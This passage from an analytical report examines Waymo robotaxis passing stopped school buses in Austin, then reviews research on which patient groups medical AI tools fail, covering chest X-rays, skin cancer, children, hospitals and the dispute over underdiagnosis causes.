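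Most of those 24 violations also date from before the fix was complete. From November 17 to March 9, Austin's total rose by six in 16 weeks, or about 0.4 a week, roughly a quarter of the earlier rate. At that rate, Waymo's cars commit somewhere between the same number of violations per mile as human drivers and about 50% more. These figures are rough because the counts are small and the fleet size is Koopman's estimate. They also make robotaxis look better than they are, because robotaxis drive many of their miles at hours when no school bus is out. The fix does seem to have reduced the problem in Austin, but these numbers don't support the claim that the cars are better than human drivers.

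The best measure would be the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which the car fails to wait. Peña cited "thousands" of encounters a week but gave no failure rate. In its December letter, NHTSA asked how many stopped school buses each Waymo car had encountered, which would provide the missing denominator.

In November 2026 Waymo said it had received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny; St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). About five months of term without a ticket would be real progress in Austin, where all 519 buses have cameras, but the claim means much less in cities without them.

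NHTSA found that most incidents came after the fix, but the rate could still have fallen sharply. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, whereas the fix had been in place for almost a year when the agency opened its query. Even if cars passed buses only a quarter as often after the fix, the total could have been larger over the longer period. If the fix had removed the whole cause, though, few incidents would have followed it.

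### Seven buses in a parking lot

In early December 2025 the Austin school district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. Hafezizadeh described it to School Transportation News as a further test of the software. Waymo called it a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

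That description suggests that Waymo suspected a narrow coverage gap. Its cars had encountered many school buses, but lights and stop arms can vary between buses, and a system trained mostly on some patterns might recognize others slowly or with low confidence. The abrupt stops beside the bus and the question on January 12 would both fit this explanation.

Waymo's cars had "another two or three violations" after the session, Hafezizadeh said. These violations are weak evidence for or against missing data as the cause, because new recordings can't change how the cars drive until engineers have used them to retrain a model, tested it and installed it. In January Waymo was still "reviewing these learnings". Soon afterwards, Peña told a Senate hearing that the company was working with the district to collect data on lighting, according to The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping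 for school buses* (2026).

If Waymo is right that the citations stopped after March, the timing fits retraining the model on the new data. It fits other changes equally well, since Peña also told the senators that Waymo had already added some fixes for the school bus incidents to its software. Finding out whether the retraining helped would require comparing the same software trained with and without the Austin recordings, and Waymo hasn't published such a comparison.

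Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, suspects a different cause, Waymo's shift towards end-to-end learning. She told The Verge that the incidents have "all the hallmarks of problems when you change architecture". Koopman speculates along the same lines. Waymo says it uses a mixture of end-to-end and modular methods, and neither critic has inside evidence of how much it uses each. If a model did learn from human driving in which people often pass stopped buses, the fault would lie in training examples that show the wrong behaviour rather than in a coverage gap.

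In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars detect and classify stopped school buses, what software the car was running during each incident, and what caused the incident. NHTSA didn't ask how many stopped school buses were in the training data or what kinds of lights they had. Seven months later, the agency asked Tesla that sort of question about fog and glare.

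## Which patients do diagnostic tools fail, and in which clinics?

Chest X-ray models tend to miss disease most often in young adults, and several studies have found that they miss it more often in Black and Hispanic patients than in white patients. Skin cancer tools have missed far more cancers on dark skin than on light skin. Several kinds of tools also do worse in hospitals and clinics unlike those that supplied their data. Nearly all of these measurements come from research models, and results by patient group are much scarcer for the products that hospitals buy.

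### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Most later work on this question starts from *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021). Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained the same type of model on three US collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then trained it on all three together, a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients.

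The models learned labels for individual diseases and a "no finding" label, which means that none of those diseases is present. The study's underdiagnosis rate is the share of X-rays showing disease that a model labels "no finding", wrongly classing a sick person as healthy. The main worry is triage, where a tool sorts patients by urgency, because a sick patient labelled healthy goes to the back of the queue.

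Only the Boston collection included race and insurance records. In that collection, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. For instance, the models underdiagnosed Hispanic women more often than white women, and the highest rates were in patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

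The same groups had fewer false alarms, because the models tended to label them "healthy". If the models were simply less accurate for Black patients, both kinds of error should have gone up.

The NIH collection showed a different pattern, with the highest rates in men and in patients over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspect that small samples explain this, and note that the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses its doctors are studying. A model may therefore fail different groups of patients in different hospitals.

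In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) set each model's threshold so that it labelled 20% of all X-rays showing disease as "no finding". The Boston model wrongly cleared about 25% of such X-rays from Black patients and 17% from Asian patients, and the Stanford model wrongly cleared 23% of those from Black patients. Most of this gap disappeared when the researchers balanced the test patients by race, age and disease rate, which the next section discusses. Even after balancing, the models still missed pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) more often in Black patients.

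Which group looks worst off also depends on which error rate is used. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of sick patients the model misses, but a doctor reading the model's output wants to know how likely a "healthy" verdict is to be wrong. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 young patients are sick and the model misses 30% of them, or 60 people, while correctly clearing 640 healthy ones. About 9% of its "healthy" verdicts are wrong. If 700 of 1,000 older patients are sick and the model misses 10% of them, or 70 people, while correctly clearing 150 healthy ones, about 32% of those verdicts are wrong. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this reversal in real data, where "healthy" verdicts were more reliable for women and younger patients than for men and older patients. They still argue that the underdiagnosis rate matters more for triage, because a sick patient isn't helped by belonging to a mostly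 healthy age group.

### A model compared with radiologists

Those models learned from disease labels that software had extracted from doctors' reports. A vision-language model can instead learn directly from X-rays paired with the reports, which in theory might avoid some of the errors in those labels. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested one such model, CheXzero, on five X-ray collections from the US, Spain and Vietnam.

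On 666 Stanford X-rays, CheXzero roughly matched or outperformed three board-certified radiologists, with areas under the curve between 0.917 and 0.938 for three conditions. But its miss rates differed much more than the radiologists' between men and women, young and old patients, and Black and white patients. The gap was widest between white men and Black women.

The p-values for these comparisons are as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, far smaller than 666 images can support, presumably because they come from comparing a thousand random resamplings of the same images. About 5% of the full Stanford collection comes from Black patients, so a test set with the same mix would have around 36 such images, and only those showing the disease count towards a miss rate. The comparison with radiologists is valuable because few studies have one, but the size of the gaps is uncertain.

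CheXzero's results on the much larger Boston collection resemble the 2021 results. It wrongly reported "no finding" more often for women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40. The rates of this error differed by around 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

Yang and colleagues then looked at 48 findings in the Spanish collection, PadChest. Miss rates for men and women differed by more than five percentage points for 31 of them, and miss rates for the youngest adults and the over-80s differed by more than 20 points for 45. The largest gap, 100 points for tracheostomy tubes, was based on 163 images in total, probably with very few from young patients.

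Training without disease labels didn't reliably reduce the gaps. CheXzero, which was trained this way, had smaller gaps than a conventional model on the Boston test images but generally larger ones on the other four collections.

### Age, race and sex in newer models

In most of the recent tests, the largest gaps are between age groups. In *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Chavoshi, Li and colleagues at Emory University ran 1,304,022 X-rays through three foundation models (Rad-DINO, CheXagent and one from Google) to sort normal images from abnormal ones. With the better of two added classifiers, all three models ranked frontal images very well, with areas under the curve of 0.95 to 0.97. But the gap between the best and worst age groups was up to 28 points for missed abnormalities and 30 points for false alarms, depending on the model and method. Averaged over all types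 of subgroup, the gaps were roughly 7 to 10 points.

Studies disagree about whether diagnostic tools perform worse on young or old patients. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) reports results about 5% worse in the two youngest age groups. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) found that models ranked older patients much less accurately. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found the best results in the middle group, aged 40 to 64, in all three datasets.

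These results can all be true at once. Many older people have some abnormality on their X-ray, so sick and healthy images look more alike and are harder to rank. The model also gives older people higher scores, both sick and healthy, so it misses fewer of the sick ones at a fixed threshold. Young people are easier to rank, but their scores are low, so more of the sick ones fall below the threshold.

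*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of racial differences so far. The researchers built 117 chest X-ray models, each using one of nine public image models to detect a single finding, such as a collapsed lung. In Boston, the typical model raised 12 more false alarms per 100 disease-free X-rays in the race group with the most false alarms than in the group with the fewest. At Stanford, the difference was 6. Within each hospital, no model showed a statistically significant difference between race groups in how well it ranked X-rays with the finding above those without it.

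Here, as described earlier, one shared threshold produces different errors in groups that a model ranks about equally well. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model caught 70% of findings in white patients but only 50% in Hispanic patients. Its false alarm rate was 28% for white patients and 13% for Hispanic patients, so a hospital that looked only at false alarms would conclude that the tool worked better for Hispanic patients.

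Few patients in a group have any one disease, so none of the race gaps in missed findings was statistically significant within a single hospital. The lack of a significant ranking gap doesn't show that ranking is equally accurate across groups, because the typical Boston test could detect only gaps above about 0.08 in area under the curve, and the typical gap was 0.06.

Smaller studies found similar patterns. *meval* (2025) reproduced the racial gap in "no finding" errors on 1,757 Boston X-rays, and again the models ranked patients about equally well in each group. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports gaps of 1.6 points for sex, 4.1 for age and 8.7 for race, but it uses a precision-based score that rises when a disease is more common. Disease rates in the study varied substantially by race, which could explain some of the 8.7-point gap.

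Diagnostic tools do not consistently work better for one sex. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets* found better results for men in all three of its collections, while *Data Scaling Laws* found results about 2% better for women. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, an audit of pneumonia detection, the model caught 205 of 250 men and 200 of 250 women with pneumonia, a difference well within chance. It wrongly flagged 55 of 250 men and 73 of 250 women without pneumonia, so the clearer harm to women in that test was unnecessary follow-up.

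Raising a model's overall accuracy doesn't reliably close any of these gaps. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of adapting Rad-DINO to eight diagnostic labels. The most elaborate method raised the area under the curve for pneumonia from 0.79 to 0.86, but it tended to widen the differences between races for that label, while narrowing them for lung lesions. The versions of the model whose internal features revealed a patient's race most clearly didn't have the largest gaps. *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* gives a more optimistic account, reporting better results for the worst-off groups with a model called RayDINO. Those groups can still lag behind the others, however, if the others' results also improve.

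### Skin cancer on dark skin

The gaps in skin cancer detection are larger than most of those for chest X-rays, though the test sets are much smaller. For *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), Daneshjou and colleagues assembled 656 photographs from Stanford's clinics. Biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis, whereas many earlier collections relied on a dermatologist's opinion of the photograph. The team matched patients with the lightest skin (types I and II on the Fitzpatrick scale) to those with the darkest (types V and VI) by diagnosis category, age and sex, so that the two groups would differ mainly in skin tone.

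They tested three existing models. ModelDerm was publicly available online, and the other two, DeepDerm and a model trained on the HAM10000 image collection, were research models.

| Model | Cancers caught, light skin | Cancers caught, dark skin | Area under the curve, light | Area under the curve, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 41% | 12% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 69% | 23% | 0.61 | 0.50 |
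| HAM10000 model | 6% | 2% | 0.72 | 0.57 |

DeepDerm ranked lesions on dark skin no better than guessing. But all three models also scored far below their published figures of around 0.9 on light skin. One reason is that the photographs show only lesions that doctors thought worth a biopsy, which leaves out the easy cases. At its standard threshold, the HAM10000 model caught almost no cancers on any skin, so its small gap of four points between light and dark skin is not evidence that it is fair.

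Only 48 of the photographs show cancers on dark skin. Lotfinia and colleagues tested the published figures and found that the gaps in cancers caught by ModelDerm and DeepDerm were much too large to be due to chance, but the gaps in area under the curve could be. Some of the difference came from rare diseases. When the test included only common diseases, ModelDerm's gap in area under the curve fell from 0.09 to 0.02, though the HAM10000 model's fell only from 0.15 to 0.13.

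Dermatologists who looked at the same photographs also missed more cancers on dark skin. The share their combined judgement caught was 44 percentage points lower than on light skin. Photographs may contain less usable information about some lesions on dark skin, and a model trained on dermatologists' opinions will reproduce their mistakes.

A 2026 test by Lotfinia and colleagues found no statistically significant difference by skin type, in either ranking or errors, but under easier conditions. They built eight skin cancer models from recent public image models and tested them on 2,394 photographs of the lightest skin and 689 of the darkest. They had trained the classifiers on other photographs from the same two collections, including plenty of dark skin. Daneshjou's models had not been trained on photographs from the Stanford collection, as is usual when a tool reaches a new clinic. The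 2026 result shows that a large gap isn't inevitable, but it is weak evidence about tools trained mostly on light skin.

The Fitzpatrick scale is a crude measure of skin tone. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, notes that it was not designed as a general scale of skin tone and that other researchers have questioned how repeatable its ratings are. Two raters may put the same patient in different groups, which would make a real gap between groups harder to detect.

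### When a doctor uses the tool

A doctor normally makes the final decision, so a tool's gap in accuracy between patient groups can differ from the gap in the diagnoses those patients receive. To test this, Groh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, showed photographs of 46 skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors from 39 countries, first without and then with suggestions from an AI system.

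Without AI suggestions, the dermatologists named the right disease 38% of the time and the primary care doctors 19% of the time. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. The suggestions raised both groups' accuracy by more than a third. They also widened the accuracy gap between skin tones by about five percentage points among primary care doctors, but didn't widen it among dermatologists.

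The AI system in this experiment was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, so the wider gap came from how the doctors used it. Perhaps they were less able to recognise a correct suggestion for dark skin. The AI still improved diagnoses for patients with dark skin, but it improved them more for patients with light skin. A model that is equally accurate for all patients could therefore still lead to unequal results in the clinic.

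Even the dermatologists' accuracy looks low, partly because the doctors saw only photographs on a screen and could not question or examine a patient. The size of the effect could be quite different in a real clinic.

### Children

In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data points to growing age bias in biomedical AI*, Hua and colleagues (2025) reviewed 181 public collections of medical images and found that children made up just under 1% of the data. Most of the machine learning papers they surveyed used public data to develop their methods.

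The five chest X-ray collections in Yang and colleagues' study show how uneven the shortage is.

| Collection | Images | Patients aged 0 to 18 (images) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 357,167 | 0 | 0% |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 223,458 | 103 | 0.05% |
| ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | 112,120 | 5,402 | 4.8% |
| PadChest (Spain) | 160,736 | 5,529 | 3.4% |
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 5,323 | 1,298 | 24.4% |

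Together that is 12,332 of 858,804 images, or 1.4%. The two collections with race records, on which most of the fairness research relies, have almost no children. So the "under 20" group that fared worst in the Boston results of 2021 must have been almost all 18- and 19-year-olds, and those results don't show how well the models work for toddlers.

Hua and colleagues took chest X-ray models trained on adults and tested them on images of children. The models raised more false alarms in children, and the rate was higher the younger the child. Anatomy probably explains some of this, because a model trained only on adults can't learn which features are normal in children. A baby's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's, and the thymus, a gland that shrinks with age, can look like an abnormal mass on an infant's X-ray.

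The models therefore seem to overdiagnose disease in children, whereas they too often classify young adults as healthy. A false alarm in a child can lead to an unnecessary referral or a CT scan, which delivers a much larger dose of radiation. The models may also miss disease in children, but measuring this would take many images of sick children, which the public collections mostly lack.

### From one hospital to another

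*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) was one of the first careful studies of how much accuracy a model loses at other hospitals. It used 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the NIH and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

A model trained at Mount Sinai had an area under the curve of 0.80 on new patients from Mount Sinai, 0.72 at the NIH and 0.76 in Indiana. Training on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH raised the score to 0.93 on new patients from those two hospitals, but only to 0.82 in Indiana.

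Most of the apparent improvement came from recognising the hospital. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH ones, and a model could tell which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 0.86. This is the same kind of shortcut as the laterality markers in the COVID-19 models.

Performance was not significantly worse at the outside hospital in two of Zech's five comparisons. Tools commonly perform worse at an outside hospital, but nobody can predict how much worse from the results at the original one.

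Differences between hospitals can also look like racial differences. In Lotfinia and colleagues' data, all the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and 77% of the Asian ones came from Stanford. When the two hospitals' data were pooled, one model wrongly reported a collapsed lung on 34% of X-rays from Asian patients who didn't have one, compared with 11% for Hispanic patients who didn't. Much of that gap may be a difference between the two hospitals. Of all 117 models, 40 had a significant racial gap in ranking on the pooled data, but none had a significant gap within either hospital. A company that pools test data from several hospitals could report a racial gap that no single hospital has, or hide one that exists.

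Performance also varies by setting within a hospital system. *Data Scaling Laws* reports that its models did 5% worse on outpatients and 3% worse on non-white patients. The researchers suspect that outpatient clinics vary more in how they take images and which conditions they see.

### Eye screening in Thailand

A tool can also fail patients by giving them no answer. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) studied a Google eye-screening tool in 11 clinics in Thailand. The tool detects retinal damage from diabetes, and in earlier tests on stored photographs it had matched specialists, with sensitivity and specificity above 90%.

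Nurses at the clinics photographed patients' retinas, often in rooms they could not darken and with a queue of patients outside. In the first six months, the tool rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to assess. It gave no result for these images, even when a nurse could see that most of the retina looked normal. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. The clinics also had to upload every image, so slow internet connections added to the delays.

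The designers had made the tool strict on purpose, because a guess from a blurred image might miss disease that leads to blindness. The rejections were therefore not misdiagnoses, and training on dimmer images might not have prevented them if the images lacked the necessary detail. The earlier tests had left out the clinic's lighting, cameras and workload. An accuracy figure that covers only the images the tool accepts leaves out the fifth that it rejected.

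The tool later worked well in real clinics for patients whose images were good enough. In Thai primary care, it caught about 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with about 85% for retina specialists who reviewed the same images (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*).

### A kidney model trained on veterans

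Gaps between patients also arise in tools that use medical records instead of images. In 2019 Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury*. Their model warned of sudden kidney damage up to 48 hours ahead. It predicted 56% of all episodes in hospital patients, with two false alerts for every correct one. The model used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, but about 94% of them were men.

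Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems*, rebuilt the main parts of the model and tested it on veterans and on patients of a large academic hospital. It did worse for women in both places. Its predicted risks of milder kidney injury were inaccurate for women, and it was worse at identifying which women would develop severe injury.

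Women made up only 6% of the 703,782 patients, but that is still more than 40,000 women, more people than many medical datasets contain. Updating the model with data from the academic hospital, where the sexes were balanced, largely fixed the problem for women there but not for women veterans. The number of women in the data therefore can't be the only cause, at least among veterans. Female veterans may differ from male ones in age and in why they are in hospital, and the records may capture their illnesses less well.

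### Which products have been tested by patient group?

The chest X-ray models above, the kidney model and two of the three skin models are research systems, and no hospital is known to have relied on them for diagnosis. They show what can go wrong with a common way of building diagnostic tools. A commercial product may have different training data and a different threshold, so its gaps could be larger or smaller.

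An AI tool for breast screening is one of the better examples of a product with independent results by patient group. In *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm in Interpreting Negative Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Studies*, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran the FDA-authorised tool on the scans of 4,855 women without cancer, choosing roughly similar numbers of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic women. The odds of a false alarm were about 1.5 times as high for Black women as for white women, and about 0.7 times as high for Asian women. They were nearly twice as high for women aged 71 to 80 as for women in their fifties. Because none of the women had cancer, the study can't show whether the tool also misses more cancers in some groups, which would be the more serious failure.

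For mammograms, the only evidence on which patients a tool fails comes from a research model that predicts cancer within five years. Lotfinia and colleagues recalculated its published results and found that its sensitivity differed by 6 points between two racial groups at one US health system, a gap that could be due to chance. They also recalculated results from pathology, where models examine tissue under a microscope, and found a gap of 17.5 points between racial groups in recognising one type of breast cancer. That gap was larger than chance would explain, although the smallest group had only 55 cases.

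Google's eye-screening tool is one of the few products with results from real clinics. But Beede and colleagues' figures describe images and clinics, so they can't show whether some patients' eyes were harder to photograph than others. Daneshjou's test of ModelDerm gives results by skin tone for the version available at the time.

More often, a study describes its patients but doesn't report results separately for each group. *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* tested software on 5,722 chest X-rays from 5,592 unselected patients in the UK. Their median age was 59, 54% were women and 79% were white. Ethnicity was missing for 9%, which leaves about 12%, or roughly 670 people, in all other ethnic groups combined. If 2% of them had lung cancer, there would be 13 cases, and missing two or three would lower the software's sensitivity for that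 group by 15 to 23 percentage points. Even a fairly large study of ordinary patients therefore can't show whether a product works equally well for minorities.

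## Is missing data really the cause?

Experiments that remove a group from the training data show that missing data can cause a performance gap. Most measured gaps between patient groups are harder to explain. The racial gaps in chest X-ray models seem to come mainly from applying one threshold to groups that differ in age and illness, though biased labels may contribute. No published experiment settles the question for self-driving cars.

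### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a model misses a disease in 30% of patients in one group and 15% in another. At least six causes could produce this difference, alone or together.

| Possible cause | What to expect if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Too few examples | The gap shrinks as developers add correctly labelled examples from the group |
| Wrong labels for the group | More examples with the same kind of label change little, but relabelling helps |
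| Shortcut | The gap changes wherever the link between the shortcut and the disease changes, such as at another hospital |
| Different disease rate or severity | The gap shrinks when testers compare patients of similar age and illness |
| Harder cases | The gap persists with plentiful data and good labels, and human experts often do worse on the group too |
| Limits of the sensor | The gap levels off with more data from the same sensor and shrinks with a better one |

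Chance can also produce a gap, more easily than many studies allow for. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled patients' recorded race at random, which removed any real racial difference, and then tested for differences in false alarms. When they treated every X-ray as independent, 52% of the tests came out significant. But many patients have several X-rays, and a model that wrongly flags one is likely to wrongly flag the next. When they resampled patients instead of images, the share fell to 5%, the rate expected by chance.

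### Taking one sex out of the training data

For *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained models to recognise 14 chest diseases while varying the share of women in the training images from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. Each split of the ChestX-ray14 collection had 48,568 images. The male and female sets contained equal numbers of images of each disease, so a difference in disease rates couldn't explain the results. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random splits and tested each model on men and women separately.

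Models trained on one sex did consistently worse on the other. Even when the minority sex supplied a quarter of the training images, the average area under the curve for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. The imbalance did not improve results for the majority sex. Models trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well on men as models trained only on men, despite being trained on half as many men. The pattern held for two other types of neural network and for the CheXpert collection, with 27,147 images per split.

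This is strong evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed little besides the mix. It is weaker evidence that the effect is large, because the 20 runs drew on the same pool of patients, and a small but consistent difference between them could easily be statistically significant.

A shortage of images from women also doesn't explain the gap between men and women in the Boston data. Women supplied 48% of those images, yet Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that their model missed disease more often in women. Missing data is a much more plausible explanation for failures in children, who are absent from some collections.

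The evidence that scarcity matters for race is weak. Black patients supplied about 19% of the Boston images with recorded race and Hispanic patients about 6%, so scarcity could be a cause. But Alloula and colleagues, as described earlier, saw little change when they balanced their fine-tuning data by race. Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained image models on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group, 5,576 apiece. The typical racial gap in false alarms was 9.6 percentage points for these models, 8.9 for models pretrained on the natural mix, and 9.3 for a model with no pretraining. However, they trained every final classifier on the natural mix, so the experiment can't rule out an effect at that stage.

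### The dispute over underdiagnosis

The Boston results started an argument within months. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue that the study couldn't show why the error rates differed, though they don't claim that the models are fair.

Part of their argument is about how common disease is in each group. In CheXpert, the "no finding" label applies to 9% of Black women over 40 and 21% of those under 40. A model that can estimate age from an X-ray will learn that younger women are more likely to be healthy. The odds of "no finding" are about 2.7 times as high in the younger group, so an ambiguous image that would get a "no finding" score of 30% for an older woman would get about 54% for a younger one. With a threshold of 50%, the model clears the younger woman and flags the older one. Even if its scores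 are perfectly calibrated, it misses a larger share of sick women in the younger group.

The same mechanism gives young women fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took the combination of more missed disease and fewer false alarms as a sign of selective underdiagnosis. That combination rules out simple noise, but a shared threshold could also produce it.

Bernhardt and colleagues also describe a problem with the labels. Suppose doctors overlook disease in 20 of 100 sick Black patients, and those 20 X-rays are labeled "no finding". A model that repeats the doctors' mistakes would match every label and appear to miss nobody, while a better model that flags all 100 patients would appear to raise 20 false alarms. The study split one collection at random, so any such mistakes would be in both the training and test sets. If the test labels were sound, the training labels would be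 too, and the model couldn't have learned the doctors' bias from them.

The labels were also unreliable because software had extracted them from radiologists' reports. On a subset that radiologists checked, CheXpert's "no finding" label had an F1 score of just 0.76. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false labels.

In a second critical letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) argued that researchers should account for other differences between groups before attributing a gap to group membership. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a reply to both letters that year.

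Their original paper had already accepted some of this. In it, they warned that the labels might contain doctors' bias and that the labelling software could also be a large source of bias. They thought this made the models more dangerous, because a model trained on such labels may also miss patients whom doctors had diagnosed correctly. They argued that a lower disease rate doesn't excuse a higher miss rate, and that setting separate thresholds for each group wouldn't easily solve the problem, partly because small groups give unreliable thresholds and racial categories have no clear boundaries.

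### How much of the claim survives?

The higher miss rates themselves are probably real. The confidence intervals in the 2021 study came from training the same model five times and testing it each time on the same patients, so they don't reflect chance differences in which patients were in the test set. But Lotfinia and colleagues rechecked 21 differences in error rates from published chest X-ray studies, and 16 remained significant after they adjusted for repeated images.

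Later work on race mostly supports Bernhardt and colleagues' view of the cause. When Glocker and colleagues rebalanced their test patients by race, age and disease rate, most of the racial gap disappeared, even though the model was unchanged. Much of the gap must therefore have come from which patients were in each group. Models also rank patients about equally well within each racial group, which fits this explanation.

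Age can explain much of the gap between patients with different insurance. Within hospitals, 116 of Lotfinia and colleagues' 117 models had significantly different false alarm rates across insurance groups. Among patients of similar age, only 18 did. Some of that drop occurred because the groups were smaller, which makes differences harder to detect. But the typical gap also fell from 8.9 percentage points to 6.3, which is only slightly above the 5.4 expected by chance.

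Age doesn't explain all of the racial gap, however. In 88 of the 117 models, false alarm rates still differed significantly by race among patients at the same hospital, in the same age band and with the same X-ray view. The comparison didn't hold the mix of diseases constant, and some diseases are harder to detect than others. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the patients their models missed were more likely than other sick patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have fluid around the lungs. If a model misses 30% of lesions and 10% of fluid cases in every racial group, it will miss 20% of cases in a group with equal numbers of each, but 14% in a group with four fluid cases for every lesion.

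The tests could also have missed a modest ranking gap. Lotfinia and colleagues checked how sensitive their test was by adding noise to the smallest group's scores. When the noise created a typical gap of about 0.04 in area under the curve, the test detected it only a quarter of the time. A shortage of data could easily cause a gap of that size without producing a significant result.

Within hospitals, 64 of the 117 models ranked patients significantly less well in some age groups than in others, and moving a threshold can't fix that. One likely reason is that cases among older patients are harder.

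Biased labels remain the least tested explanation. *From Detection to Mitigation* compared how often radiologists disagreed about patients in different groups, found no group with disproportionate disagreement, and inferred that label noise was probably not a major cause. The comparison is evidence against random errors as a major cause but provides little evidence about shared errors, because radiologists who all overlook the same sign in the same patients will agree with one another.

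### Reading race from an X-ray

A model could use race as a shortcut only if the image reveals it. Radiologists generally can't identify a patient's race from an X-ray, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained models that could (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022). Their models predicted self-reported race with areas under the curve of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

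The team then looked for an obvious clue. Predictions from body mass index alone scored 0.55, barely better than guessing, and those from disease labels scored at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Removing bone density information made little difference. In most cases, a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole.

Researchers disagree about how the models predict race. Gichoya and colleagues found that prediction still worked within a single hospital or a single type of equipment, which suggests that local imaging habits aren't the explanation. *RadDiff* (2026) compared X-rays that a model confidently classified as coming from white or Asian patients, and attributes the ability largely to non-biological confounders.

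A model trained to diagnose disease may not need information about a patient's race. Researchers usually check whether it has encoded race by freezing the model and training a small classifier to predict race from its internal features. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) ran this check on their own diagnostic models in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, and the classifier scored only about 0.64. They also cite work by Glocker and colleagues in which race could be predicted from single-disease models about as well as from a model trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that learning to diagnose had added little or no racial shortcut.

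Sutariya and Petersen tried to remove racial information by altering the images. The table shows the results when they trained on Boston X-rays and tested on Stanford ones. All figures are areas under the curve, or differences between them.

| Change to the images | Predicting race | Detecting disease | Average racial gap in detecting disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Stronger local contrast | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |
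| Cropping to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Masking the area outside the lungs | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

They recommend cropping, which reduced racial information with almost no loss of accuracy. But removing more of this information didn't narrow the gap in detecting disease. Masking removed the most and left the gap unchanged, while stronger contrast removed none and narrowed the gap slightly. In this experiment, race doesn't seem to have been the main source of the gap.

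Glocker and colleagues studied a foundation model pretrained on over 800,000 X-rays from India and the US, a figure reported by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2022), they compared it with their own reference model on 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients. The foundation model's disease-related features differed significantly between men and women and between Asian and Black patients, and its performance was uneven enough that it might be unsafe for clinical use, according to RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023). A very large dataset doesn't guarantee even performance. But it can still have few patients from some groups, so this result doesn't rule out missing data as the cause.

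### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

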